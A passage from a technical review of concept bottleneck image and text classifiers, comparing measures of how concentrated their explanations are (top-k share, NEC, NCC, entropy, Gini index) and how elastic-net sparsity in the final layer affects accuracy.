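The same calculation gives the share held by a list of fixed length. The top five of 1,000 concepts are the largest 0.5%. Since 0.5% of draws lie more than 2.81 from zero, the top five hold about $e^{-2.81^2/2} \approx 0.019$, or 2%, of the total. The top five of 32 concepts, the length of LM4CV's shortest concept list for CUB, would hold about 37%.

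With 10,000 concepts, the top five would hold 0.23%, and the top five for LaBo's songbird held about 0.24%. The close match is partly luck, since LaBo's contributions are not centred on zero and the published figures are rounded. Still, we would expect a share about this small from 10,000 contributions if none were unusually large.

The exact percentages depend on the distribution. A contribution is a weight times a score, and if the weights and scores are independent and normally distributed, their products have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Covering 95% of the total then takes about 64% of the concepts, and the top five of 1,000 hold about 4%, which is still far from a short explanation. For five concepts out of 1,000 to hold most of the total, a few contributions would have to be hundreds of times larger than the typical one, and a squared penalty discourages such large differences.

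### Synonyms, weak evidence or noise

A long tail of small contributions can have three causes. The concept list may describe one strong cue in many ways, the class may depend on many weak, independent cues, or the final layer may give accidental weights to irrelevant concepts.

Accidental weights can make up most of the total absolute contribution while barely changing the class score. Suppose five relevant concepts contribute +1 each, and 1,000 irrelevant ones have normally distributed contributions with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The irrelevant contributions have an absolute sum of about 16, which is 76% of the total for all concepts, and it takes more than 700 concepts to cover 95% of that total. But the positive and negative irrelevant contributions mostly cancel, so together they typically move the class score by only about 0.6 ($0.02\times\sqrt{1000}$). By contrast,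 twelve synonyms that contribute 0.25 each add 3.0 to the score because their contributions all have the same sign.

Three tests can tell these situations apart, although a real model may well contain a mixture.

| Source of the long tail | Merge the synonyms | Refit on new images | Fit a sparse layer instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cue, many synonyms | the explanation becomes short | weights stay similar | accuracy holds |
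| many weak, independent cues | the explanation stays long | weights stay broadly similar | accuracy falls |
| accidental weights | the explanation stays long | weights change, often in sign | accuracy holds or improves |

Merging concepts is easy in a linear layer because their contributions add up. This works for the sparse version of LaBo that Srivastava and colleagues fitted. For the many-coloured songbird, "beautiful little bird with a very colorful plumage" contributes 3.98, and two other phrases about colourfulness contribute 0.43 and 0.41. Together they make up 94% of the summed contributions, so the five-item list is mostly about colourfulness. Merging concepts in the dense version would require sorting 10,000 phrases into groups.

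In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) automate the grouping for a model that classifies images from written captions. They mask a phrase and record how far the class score drops, cluster phrases with similar embeddings, and add up the drops within each cluster. This gives each cluster one name and one importance score. However, if masking a phrase raises the class score, the method counts the change as zero, so opposing evidence within a cluster can't cancel. For a linear final layer, it would be better to add the signed contributions.

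Another way to remove synonyms is to choose concepts one at a time, as Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, do. They start with a large sparse-autoencoder dictionary and a black-box classifier. In each round they fit the concepts chosen so far to the classifier's outputs and add a concept that helps explain what is left over. A synonym of a chosen concept explains little of the remainder, so it has little chance of selection. On five of six image datasets, the result used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the same dictionary. The savings on text were larger still:

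| Text dataset | Linear classifier on the dictionary | AnyBottle |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 31,477 concepts, 90.4% accuracy | 94 concepts, 90.4% accuracy |
| PubMed-20k (roles of sentences in medical abstracts) | 25,893 concepts, 73.6% accuracy | 100 concepts, 76.0% accuracy |

Synonyms alone wouldn't explain why accuracy rose on PubMed, because splitting an effect among them does not make predictions worse. Accidental weights do, so the larger classifier probably had many of them. The image dictionaries were also highly redundant. When Stammer and colleagues picked concepts at random, an average of 231 were enough to come within 2.1 percentage points of the black-box classifier, though information leakage could also contribute to that result.

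The exception was ISIC2018, a dataset of skin lesions, where AnyBottle needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. On three of the datasets of everyday photographs, 27 or fewer were enough for 90%. Stammer and colleagues attribute the difference to ISIC2018's difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak, noisy black-box classifier. ISIC2018 is the best candidate here for a task whose evidence is really spread over many concepts, but some of the extra concepts may only reproduce the classifier's mistakes. On the other datasets, where a small set of concepts is enough, a short account of the task exists, but the dense classifier may not have relied on those concepts.

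Removing the strongest inputs can rule out noise as the whole explanation. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this with the unnamed features of ordinary networks in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. A dense layer that judged whether film reviews were positive was 91.5% accurate, and it was still 91.3% accurate without its five highest-weighted features. On ImageNet, removing the ten highest-weighted features per class reduced accuracy from 74.0% to 55.2%. If the remaining weights had been accidental, accuracy would have fallen to chance. The test can't distinguish synonyms from weak cues, because the remaining features could replace the missing ones in either case.

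The most direct test for noise would be to refit the final layer on new samples, which would take little compute because the concept layer can stay frozen. No one seems to have published such a study for the dense final layer of a concept bottleneck model. The closest is *Beyond SAEs*, which compares dictionaries from different training seeds. On its two measures of agreement, the five kinds of autoencoder scored between 0.64 and 0.91, where higher means more consistent. But the comparison varies the seed rather than the sample, and it measures the consistency of the concepts an autoencoder finds, not of the weights a classifier gives them.

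Ogutu and colleagues compared ridge and the lasso on simulated genetic data, where the true effects are known. They trained on 2,000 animals with 9,990 genetic markers each and predicted the genetic value of another 1,000. Ridge's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the true values, while the lasso, which used only some of the markers, reached 0.92. Ogutu and colleagues consider ridge ideal when many variables have small, normally distributed effects, but most of the markers in this simulation were irrelevant. Ridge still gave every marker a weight, so widely spread weights are not evidence that many variables affect the outcome.

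### In defence of dense layers

If a prediction depends on many concepts, a faithful explanation has to be long, and a short one would describe a different model. A doctor who weighs forty weak signs could tell a patient the top five, but those five alone wouldn't be the reason for the diagnosis.

Some designers of sparse models accept part of this argument. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) trains text classifiers with one penalty on the size of the concept activations and another that grows as the activations spread over more concepts, but it does not assume that all tasks should use concepts equally sparsely. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) selects concepts for each image and attributes its loss of accuracy to the resulting sparsity. The accuracy gap between this model and a version without selection closes as the model uses more concepts per image. So the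 tail contains useful information, although we can't tell from higher accuracy whether this information matches the concepts' names.

A weaker defence is that a class can need many concepts even when each of its images needs only a few. De Santis and colleagues point out that ImageNet's pineapples include both peeled ones and ones growing in a field. The class needs concepts for both. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also objects to the absolute-value penalty because it switches a concept off for a whole class or for all images, and calls the usual trade-off between sparsity and accuracy ad hoc. Its own model selects concepts separately for each image, and some concepts were active for only one image of a class. These are good reasons for keeping many weights per class, but they don't justify a diffuse explanation of one photograph.

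Dense final layers were still in use in late 2026. EA-CBM, from Yan and colleagues, uses one with lists of 15 to 1,087 concepts. They fit it without an absolute-value penalty and choose the weight decay, which may be zero, by cross-validation. Their stated reason is to expose how concepts contribute to the classification. A sparse linear layer exposes the contributions just as exactly, so their reason justifies making the layer linear but not making it dense. A user can read all 60 weights for their dataset of building façades, which has 15 concepts and four architectural styles, but 1,087 concepts and 101 dishes require nearly 110,000 weights.

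Even then, the explanations could be less diffuse than the normal model suggests, because each contribution depends on the concept's score as well as its weight. In the food dataset, each dish comes with a list of about 12 of the 1,087 concepts. If the scores recorded only whether a concept was on the dish's list, and all concepts were equally common, a listed concept would score about +9.3 after standardising and an unlisted one about −0.11. With weights of equal size, the 12 listed concepts would make up half of the total absolute contribution, compared with about 4% for the top 12 in the normal model. Training should raise that share by giving larger weights to the concepts that identify the dish. Real scores are graded, so the true share could be quite different.

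AnyBottle, by Stammer and colleagues, also uses an ordinary linear layer, but only after cutting the list to the concepts the task needs. Its concept scores are never negative and are exactly zero when the autoencoder unit is inactive. AnyBottle rescales the scores without subtracting a mean, so an inactive concept contributes nothing, however large its weight. Two concepts were enough for the model to pass 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but it needed 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

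## Measures of how concentrated an explanation is

The length of an explanation depends on the rule for counting its concepts. For the same prediction, one rule can give 4 concepts and another 451. Papers on concept bottleneck models usually count a layer's nonzero weights or the largest contributions to a prediction. Research on explaining models through their input features, such as pixels, has added entropy and the Gini index, which also work for concepts.

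Most of these measures start by turning contributions into shares. For one image and one class, let $a_k$ be the contribution of concept $k$. Its share of the absolute total is

$$p_k = \frac{|a_k|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines shares this way for input features. Below, $p_{(1)}$ is the largest share, $p_{(2)}$ the next largest, and so on.

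Shares leave out the signs of the contributions and their overall size, and the size can matter. De Santis and colleagues show DN-CBM's explanation for a photograph of a melanoma, which lists "magnesium" at +0.05 and "ted" at +0.03, while the other 4,094 concepts add up to zero. The explanation is extremely concise by these figures, but the two concepts add only 0.08 to the class score. The model gave melanoma a probability of 17%, barely above the 14% expected from a random guess among seven diagnoses.

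Shares also don't show how hard an explanation is to read. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of mathematical definitions, describes an explanation's complexity as the mental effort of understanding it and says that the formulas in use are all based on some notion of size.

A made-up explanation makes the measures easy to compare. One concept holds half of the absolute total, and 500 others hold 0.1% each.

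### The share of a fixed-length list

The top-$k$ share is the part of the absolute total that the $k$ largest contributions hold:

$$S_k = p_{(1)} + p_{(2)} + \dots + p_{(k)}$$

In the made-up explanation, the top-five share is 50.4%. The top-five share is the most direct test of whether a short list accounts for a class score, but it doesn't show how the rest of the score is distributed. Ten equal contributions would give nearly the same share, 50%, and a reader could read all ten.

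The top-five share also depends on how many concepts the model has. The five-concept version of LM4CV has a share of 100% for every image, however evenly the five concepts contribute.

### Counting the weights

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the number of effective concepts, or NEC, to compare models with different kinds of final layer. With $C$ classes,

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{k}\mathbf{1}[w_{jk}\neq 0]$$

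The bracket equals 1 for a nonzero weight and 0 otherwise, so NEC is the average number of concepts connected to a class. In a dense layer, NEC equals the total number of concepts, which is 10,000 for LaBo on the CUB bird photographs. LF-CBM's sparse layer for ImageNet has an NEC of about 35. Srivastava and colleagues mainly use an NEC of 5, so that people can easily inspect every concept behind a decision. They also intended a low NEC to limit information leakage.

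NEC is easy to compute because it needs no images, but for the same reason it can't distinguish a photograph with one dominant contribution from a photograph with thirty equal ones. It also counts a weight of 0.001 the same as a weight of 3. De Santis and colleagues leave out weights of 0.1 or less, for clarity, when they draw diagrams of the concepts that M-CBM uses for a class, but those weights still count towards NEC.

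A low NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. At an NEC of 5, a model with three classes has 15 nonzero weights. A concept needs at least one of them to affect a prediction, so the model can use at most 15 concepts. A two-class model with a single output can use only five. De Santis and colleagues consider this limit too strict for varied classes, such as ImageNet's pineapples. They therefore proposed the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts contributions instead of weights.

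They report how many concepts M-CBM uses when they set either measure to 5. The third column of the table gives the limit that an NEC of 5 imposes.

| Dataset | Classes | Most concepts possible at NEC = 5 | Concepts available | In use at NEC = 5 | In use at NCC = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 7 | 35 | 73 | 29 | 47 |
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 1,000 | 278 | 253 | 271 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,648 | 2,343 | 2,572 |

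Only the skin-lesion model has more concepts available than the limit allows. With NCC set to 5, it uses 47 concepts, which would be impossible at an NEC of 5. The limit doesn't constrain the other two models, because it is far above the number of concepts they have. They still use more concepts under NCC because an NCC of 5 is a weaker restriction for them than an NEC of 5. The case for replacing NEC is therefore strongest for tasks with few classes, which include many medical ones.

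### Counting the contributions

To compute NCC for one image and one class, sort the contributions by absolute size and add them up from the top until they reach a chosen fraction $\tau$ of the absolute total. The number of concepts this takes is

$$n_\tau = \min\Bigl\{\kappa : p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(\kappa)} \ge \tau\Bigr\}$$

NCC is the average of $n_\tau$ over all images and all classes. De Santis and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95. In the made-up explanation, the large contribution covers 50% and reaching 95% takes another 450 small ones, so $n_{0.95}$ is 451.

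M-CBM's explanation for an ImageNet photograph of a wedding, which it correctly labelled "Bridegroom" with 75% confidence, is much shorter:

| Concept | Contribution | Running share |
|---|---|---|
| bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet | +4.07 | 41.8% |
| group of people in celebratory or formal attire | +2.06 | 62.9% |
| men's suit jacket with dress shirt and necktie | +1.62 | 79.6% |
| wedding dress bodice and upper skirt | +1.27 | 92.6% |
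| standing person in formal or distinctive clothing | +0.46 | 97.3% |
| sum of the other 2,643 concepts | +0.26 | 100% |

Five concepts cover 97.3% of the total, and four are not enough for 95%, so the count is five. However, these percentages assume that all the other contributions are positive, and the +0.26 is a signed sum. If the other concepts' absolute contributions add up to $R$, the top five hold

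$$\frac{9.48}{9.48+R}$$

This falls below 95% once $R$ exceeds 0.50. Positive contributions of 0.39 and negative ones of −0.13 would be enough, since their signed sum is 0.26 but their absolute values add up to 0.52. The explanation would then need at least six concepts, though the top five would still hold most of the total unless the cancellation were very large.

De Santis and colleagues show two other models' explanations for the same photograph. If no contributions cancel, DN-CBM's explanation takes four concepts to cover 95% and LF-CBM's takes only three: "a wedding", "waiting at the altar" and "groom". LF-CBM has the best explanation by this count, but counting contributions can't detect two problems. LF-CBM was only 13.5% confident in its answer, and DN-CBM, though 95% confident, got its third-largest contribution from a concept named "bejing".

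### How NEC and NCC are related

De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC equals NEC at full coverage ($\tau = 1$) as long as no concept score is exactly zero. A contribution is a weight times a score, so if the score is never zero, the contribution is zero exactly when the weight is. A class with $m$ nonzero weights therefore has $m$ nonzero contributions for every image, and since each is nonzero, covering the entire total takes all $m$. Because $m$ is the same for every image, averaging over images and classes gives the average of $m$ over the classes, which is NEC.

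The assumption is reasonable for M-CBM, since a standardised score is almost never exactly zero. It fails for AnyBottle, whose inactive concepts score exactly zero, so its NCC at full coverage would be lower than its NEC. A model's NCC can't exceed its NEC at any coverage level, but a model with an NCC of 5 may have a much higher NEC.

NCC still penalises a class somewhat for using many concepts, because standardised concepts also contribute when they are absent. Suppose a class has 40 nonzero weights of equal size $w$, and each of its images shows four of the 40 concepts. If each concept appears in 2% of the training images, its standardised value is +7.0 when present and −0.14 when absent. The four visible concepts contribute $28w$ in absolute terms and the 36 absent ones about $5w$, so the visible ones make up 84% of the total. Covering 80% then takes four concepts, but covering 95% takes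 29. If each concept appeared in only 0.1% of images, the four visible ones would make up 99% of the total and would cover either threshold. The penalty for a large vocabulary is therefore smallest when the concepts are rare, as they tend to be in a dataset with 1,000 classes.

### Counting only the positive contributions

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) use a similar count for a different kind of model. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image classifier and pass only the autoencoder's concepts on to the later layers. Those layers use a design called B-cos, in which the output for any given image equals a matrix times the input. The matrix changes from image to image, so the layers are not linear in the usual sense, but each class score is still an exact sum of concept contributions, with no bias term. In one of their examples, a concept for the colour yellow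 contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues count the concepts needed to cover 80% of the positive contributions for an image and compare this with the number of concepts active anywhere in the image. The number of active concepts can be large even though the autoencoder allows only a few at each position (16 in the last block of a ResNet-50), because different parts of the image can activate different concepts. Across several networks and layers, they find that covering 80% of the positive contributions takes far fewer concepts than are active.

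That comparison combines two effects. Some active concepts contribute little to the class, which makes its explanation shorter than the list of active concepts. But the count also leaves out the last 20% of the total positive contribution and everything that lowers the score, so it would be lower than the number of active concepts even if all of them contributed equally. Some of the counted concepts may also carry little information about the class. In an early block of one network, the researchers found a small set of concepts that contributed to every decision.

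### Entropy and squared shares

Other measures use all the shares instead of stopping at a cutoff. Bhatt and colleagues measure an explanation's complexity by the entropy of its shares:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy ranges from zero, when one concept has the entire share, to $\ln d$, when all $d$ concepts have equal shares. The made-up explanation has an entropy of 3.80. The exponential of entropy, $e^H$, is easier to interpret because it equals $n$ when $n$ concepts have equal shares. Here it is about 45, so by this measure the explanation is as spread out as one with 45 equal contributions.

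Bhatt and colleagues developed the measure to combine explanations from different methods, which can differ for the same prediction. If one method gives two features the values −1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and +1, each explanation has an entropy of zero. Their average, −0.5 and +0.5, has the highest entropy possible for two features. Bhatt and colleagues therefore search for combinations whose entropy is no higher than that of any of the originals. With a linear final layer there is no such choice, because the contributions are fixed once the zero point of the concept scores is set.

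Another way to turn shares into a count is to square them, add them up and take the inverse:

$$N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

This measure also gives $n$ for $n$ equal shares. Squaring makes small shares almost irrelevant, since a share of 0.1% becomes one millionth. In the made-up explanation, the large contribution adds 0.25 to the sum and the 500 small ones together add 0.0005, so the result is 1/0.2505, or about 3.99.

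Both counts belong to one family, which ecologists use to express the diversity of species:

$$N_q = \Bigl(\sum_k p_k^{\,q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At $q = 0$ the formula counts the nonzero shares, and the made-up explanation has 501 of them. As $q$ approaches 1 it gives the exponential of the entropy, which is 45, and at $q = 2$ it gives the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, which is 4. As $q$ grows without limit it approaches $1/p_{(1)}$, which depends only on the largest share and is 2 here. Choosing $q$ therefore means deciding how much small contributions should count.

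### The Gini index

The Gini index is best known as a measure of income inequality. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute contributions of input features. With the shares sorted from smallest, $p_{[1]}$, to largest, $p_{[d]}$, their formula is

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_{[k]}\,\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

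The index is 0 when all shares are equal and rises as the explanation becomes more concentrated. The paper gives its value as 1.0 when one feature holds the entire share, but the formula gives $1 - 1/d$ for $d$ concepts, so a model with five concepts can never score above 0.80. The paper also describes the index as 0.5 minus the area under the curve of cumulative shares. That is half of what the formula gives, so scores depend on which version a program uses.

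A more serious problem is that the Gini index depends on concepts that contribute nothing. The made-up explanation has an index of 0.50. Adding 1,500 concepts to the model that contribute zero to this prediction raises the index to 0.87, although the explanation is the same. The other share-based measures in this section don't change, because a share of zero adds nothing to them.

Rewriting the formula shows why. Let $r$ be a concept's rank counted from the largest share, so that $r = d-k+1$. Then

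$$d\,(1-G) = 2\sum_{r=1}^{d} r\,p_{(r)} - 1$$

Unused concepts come last and have zero shares, so they don't affect the right-hand side. Adding them increases $d$, so $1-G$ must shrink by the same factor. The quantity $d(1-G)$ is also more useful than the index itself, because it equals $n$ when $n$ concepts contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing. For the made-up explanation it is about 252, with or without the unused concepts.

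For sparse models with long concept lists, the Gini index is nearly always close to 1, so it barely distinguishes a short explanation from a fairly long one. With M-CBM's 2,648 ImageNet concepts, an explanation with five equal contributions has an index of 0.998, and one with 25 has an index of 0.991.

Chalasani and colleagues faced a related problem with images of handwritten digits, which are mostly black, so even an ordinary network's explanations can have a high Gini index. They therefore report how much the index changes with adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered by small worst-case amounts. The index rose by an average of 0.06 on the digits and 0.17 on a dataset of emails described by 57 numbers. Subtracting the ordinary network's index allows a fair comparison within a dataset but not between datasets, because features that never contribute also shrink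 differences in the index. The 1,500 unused concepts above, for example, would cut any difference to a quarter of its size. The larger gain on the emails therefore doesn't show that adversarial training worked better there.

### Where the measures disagree

The next table shows the measures for three explanations. The last column uses the model from the previous section, in which 1,000 contributions follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The values for "Bridegroom" are based on the assumption that nothing cancels in the remainder, and the ranges run from the case where the remainder belongs to a single concept to the case where it is split equally among all 2,643.

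| Measure | "Bridegroom" | One strong concept, 500 weak ones | 1,000 normally distributed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-five share | 97% | 50% | 2% |
| Concepts covering 80% | 4 | 301 | about 500 |
| Concepts covering 95% | 5 | 451 | about 750 |
| Exponential of the entropy | 4.5 to 5.5 | 45 | about 750 |
| Inverse of the summed squares | 3.75 | 4.0 | about 640 |
| Gini index | 0.97 to 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

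All the counts show a short explanation for "Bridegroom" and a very long one for the normally distributed contributions, but they differ for the explanation with one strong concept and a long tail. Measured by the summed squares, that explanation is about as concise as "Bridegroom", even though any short list of its concepts would leave out half of its total.

The disagreement grows with the length of the tail. If $n$ weak concepts share the second half of the total equally, the counts are

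$$n_{0.95} \approx 1 + 0.9\,n, \qquad e^H = 2\sqrt{n}, \qquad N_2 = \frac{4n}{n+1}$$

With 50,000 weak concepts instead of 500, covering 95% would take about 45,000 concepts and the exponential of the entropy would be 447, but the inverse of the summed squares would still be just under 4. That inverse is a good measure of whether a few concepts dominate, but it poorly measures whether they account for the score. The top-$k$ share and the coverage count measure this more directly. None of these measures tests whether the listed concepts would be enough to produce the same decision.

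### Choices that change the count

The coverage level can affect the number of concepts counted more than the model does. In the made-up explanation, the strong concept covers 50% by itself, but covering 51% takes 11 concepts and covering 99% takes 491. For "Bridegroom", covering 90% takes four concepts and covering 95% takes five. The number needed for 99% depends on how the remaining 0.26 is divided, which the published list doesn't include. De Santis and colleagues use 95% and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use 80%, so their counts would not be comparable even if they treated negative contributions the same way.

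That treatment can have a large effect. Suppose the strong concept in the made-up explanation is positive, and half of the weak ones are positive and half negative. Covering 80% of the absolute total then takes 301 concepts, while covering 80% of the positive total takes 101. The weak contributions cancel in the signed sum, so the strong concept alone accounts for 100% of it.

Counting only positive contributions can miss evidence against a prediction. For the melanoma photograph, LF-CBM wrongly predicted a vascular lesion. The two largest contributions were "NOT dryness or scaling" at +1.16 and "NOT hair follicles" at +1.09, followed by "NOT Bleeding" at −0.38. The first two make up 97% of the positive total but only 83% of the absolute total, and listing only those two would leave out "NOT Bleeding", the main evidence against the wrong diagnosis.

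The shifts that leave every prediction unchanged can still change these measures. In the made-up great grey shrike example, covering 95% takes all four concepts. Adding 100 to every image's "pale grey back" score and correcting the biases raises that concept's contribution from 1.5 to 101.5, which is 96% of the new absolute total, so the count drops from four to one. NEC isn't affected because the weights stay the same. However, adding the same number to a concept's weights for all classes also changes no prediction, and it can turn many zero weights into nonzero ones, which raises NEC. Counts are therefore comparable only if the models use the same zero point, such as the training average, and similar penalties on the weights.

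NCC also depends on which classes are counted. By default, it averages over all classes, although De Santis and colleagues note that it can also be computed for the predicted class alone. A user normally sees the explanation for the predicted class, which is only one of the 200 classes averaged on CUB. If that explanation used 50 concepts and those for the other 199 classes used 4.8 on average, NCC would still be about 5.

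The predicted class may well have a shorter explanation than the other classes. In the example of the class with 40 equal weights, an image from another class may show none of the 40 concepts. All 40 then contribute the same small amount, and covering 95% takes 38 of them. Most classes are wrong for any given image, so averaging over all of them can bring NCC close to 95% of NEC and largely defeat the purpose of introducing it. M-CBM is only about one to three percentage points more accurate at an NCC of 5 than at an NEC of 5. De Santis and colleagues attribute the small difference to the high coverage level, but averaging over all classes could also contribute. Computing NCC for the predicted class alone would fit its stated purpose better.

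Finally, the average can be low even when some explanations are long. NCC is 5 if every explanation takes five concepts, but also if 90% of them take two and 10% take 32. Srivastava and colleagues plotted the number of nonzero weights per class for VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5, on CUB and on a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Most classes had around five, and a small number had more. A similar plot for NCC, with one count per image, would show how often users see long explanations.

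Long explanations may also be concentrated in certain classes or groups of people. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" to describe whether a property of explanations is the same across inputs, especially across subgroups. On the skin lesions, M-CBM at an NCC of 5 learned more concepts for melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles) than for dermatofibromas (benign nodules). De Santis and colleagues suggest that the very unequal numbers of training images could explain this difference. A doctor using the model could therefore see explanations of different lengths for the two diagnoses, even though the reported average is 5.

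## Making explanations sparse and what it costs in accuracy

Ordinary training rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so a concise explanation needs a training method that does. Most sparse concept bottleneck models use the elastic net, a penalty that statisticians introduced in 2005. On ImageNet it can remove more than 99% of the weights. Accuracy falls by a few percentage points to more than ten, depending mainly on the concepts. Other models keep more weights but switch off most concepts for each image.

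### How a weight becomes exactly zero

With $\ell_i$ the classification loss on training image $i$, the elastic net chooses the weights and biases that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i \;+\; \lambda\Bigl[\alpha\sum_{j,k}|w_{jk}| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j,k}w_{jk}^2\Bigr]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the mixture, from only the squared part at $\alpha=0$ to only the absolute part at $\alpha=1$. LF-CBM and M-CBM both use $\alpha=0.99$.

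A regression with one concept shows where the zeros come from. Let the concept score and the target both have mean zero and variance one, and let $r$ be their correlation. Half the mean squared error is then $\tfrac12 w^2 - rw$ plus a constant. For a positive weight, the derivative of error plus penalty is

$$\bigl(1+\lambda(1-\alpha)\bigr)\,w-(r-\lambda\alpha)$$

If $r$ is larger than $\lambda\alpha$, the derivative reaches zero at a positive weight, and that weight is the best one. If $r$ is smaller, the derivative is positive for every $w>0$, so any positive weight makes the total worse. The same argument rules out negative weights unless $r$ is below $-\lambda\alpha$. Both cases fit in one formula:

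$$w=\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\frac{\max(|r|-\lambda\alpha,\;0)}{1+\lambda(1-\alpha)}$$

At $\alpha=0$ the threshold disappears and the weight is $r/(1+\lambda)$, which is zero only when $r$ is zero, so the squared penalty alone sets hardly any weights to zero.

With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.99$, the threshold is 0.099. A concept with a correlation of 0.05 gets no weight, and one with a correlation of 0.50 gets a weight of 0.40. The penalty also shrinks the nonzero weights, which can reduce accuracy by itself.

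In a layer with many concepts, the same test applies to each concept, using whatever the other concepts leave unexplained. The test is fair only if all the scores are on the same scale. A concept with scores ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect, so its absolute penalty would be a tenth as large. The solver that most of these models use therefore takes standardised scores as input.

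### What the squared part still does

The squared part makes up only 1% of the mixture, but it determines how identical concepts share their weight. The absolute part is the same however the weight is split, while the squared part is smallest when the split is equal. Exact copies therefore get equal weights, as in a dense layer, and all of them appear in the explanation.

Near-copies usually don't share. Take again two concepts that correlate at 0.95 with each other, and at 0.60 and 0.55 with the target:

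| Penalty | First concept | Second concept |
|---|---|---|
| squared only ($\alpha=0$, $\lambda=0.1$) | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| half and half ($\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda=0.2$) | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| mostly absolute ($\alpha=0.99$, $\lambda=0.1$) | 0.50 | 0 |

In the last row, the first concept leaves too little for the second to explain. At this mixture, the layer removes most near-synonyms without anyone comparing their names.

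The squared part also makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which helps some solvers converge faster. Older elastic-net solvers couldn't handle deep-learning datasets, so Wong and colleagues wrote one called GLM-SAGA. It fits ImageNet models for a series of penalties within hours on one graphics processor. LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and M-CBM all use it.

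### Choosing one model from a series

A single fit gives one level of sparsity, and nobody knows in advance which $\lambda$ will produce the level they want. GLM-SAGA therefore fits a regularisation path, a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties. The path starts at a penalty so strong that every weight is zero. As $\lambda$ falls, more concepts pass the threshold, until the layer is dense. Researchers then pick one model from the path, and they have used different rules for this:

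- Wong and colleagues took the sparsest model whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best.
- Oikarinen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that LF-CBM had 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. Depending on the length of the concept list, that is between 0.7% and 15% of all weights. They found that decisions were still interpretable at this level and accuracy still good.
- Srivastava and colleagues fixed the average number of nonzero weights per class, the NEC, in advance.

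To reach an exact NEC, Srivastava and colleagues lower $\lambda$ by a constant factor at each step and take the model whose NEC is closest to the target. They then delete the smallest nonzero weights until the NEC matches the target. For example, if a layer for 200 bird species has 1,060 nonzero weights, its NEC is 5.3, and deleting the 60 smallest lowers it to 5. Deletion can only lower the NEC, so the chosen model's NEC must be at or above the target.

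The older level of about 30 weights per class is still in use. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares several methods on five datasets with ResNet-50 features, all with NECs between about 25 and 34. Results at this level can't be compared directly with results at an NEC of 5.

### The cost of sparsity and the cost of concepts

In 2021, Wong and colleagues measured how sparsity alone affects accuracy by fitting sparse layers to the unnamed features of ordinary networks. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74.03% to 72.24%, and they report that an accurate layer needs only about 20 of the 2,048 features per class. Accuracy fell from 91.5% to 90.4% in classifying film reviews. The largest drop, from 83.3% to 77.4%, was in classifying ten kinds of scene. The sparse layer was better at detecting insulting comments, with 77.1% accuracy against 72.7%, as would be expected if many of the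 dense layer's weights were accidental.

These losses are small partly because the selection rule excludes any model that loses much accuracy on held-out data. The small number of features needed to stay within that limit is more informative.

A concept bottleneck model also loses accuracy because it replaces the network's features with named concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues report figures that separate this loss from the loss due to sparsity. Both sparse models in the table have 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

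| Dataset | Backbone trained on | Features, dense layer | Features, sparse layer | LF-CBM (concepts, sparse layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CUB | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | captioned pictures (CLIP) | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | captioned pictures (CLIP) | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| Places365 | ImageNet | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |

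In the first two rows, where the backbone was trained on the task itself, sparsity lowers accuracy by less than two points, and switching to concepts lowers it by about two more. In the other rows, where the backbone was trained on something else, a sparse layer on its features loses between 6 and 12 points, and concepts recover part of the loss. This is probably because no small group of general-purpose features identifies a class, whereas GPT-3 generated the concepts specifically for these classes.

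The accuracy lost by making the final layer sparse therefore depends on how closely its inputs match the classes. But if each "concept" simply detected a class, the layer could use one concept per class without losing accuracy, and the explanation would not show why the model chose that class.

### Accuracy with five concepts

The choice of concepts matters even more when the explanation has to be shorter. With the same kind of backbone, LF-CBM's accuracy falls from about 72% at its usual setting to 60.3% at an NEC of 5 on ImageNet, and from 74.3% to 53.5% on CUB.

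De Santis and colleagues compared newer models in 2026 at a fixed NCC, the average number of concepts that cover 95% of the absolute contributions. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5, then the average accuracy over six NCC levels from 5 to 30. For skin lesions, it gives balanced accuracy, which counts all seven diagnoses equally.

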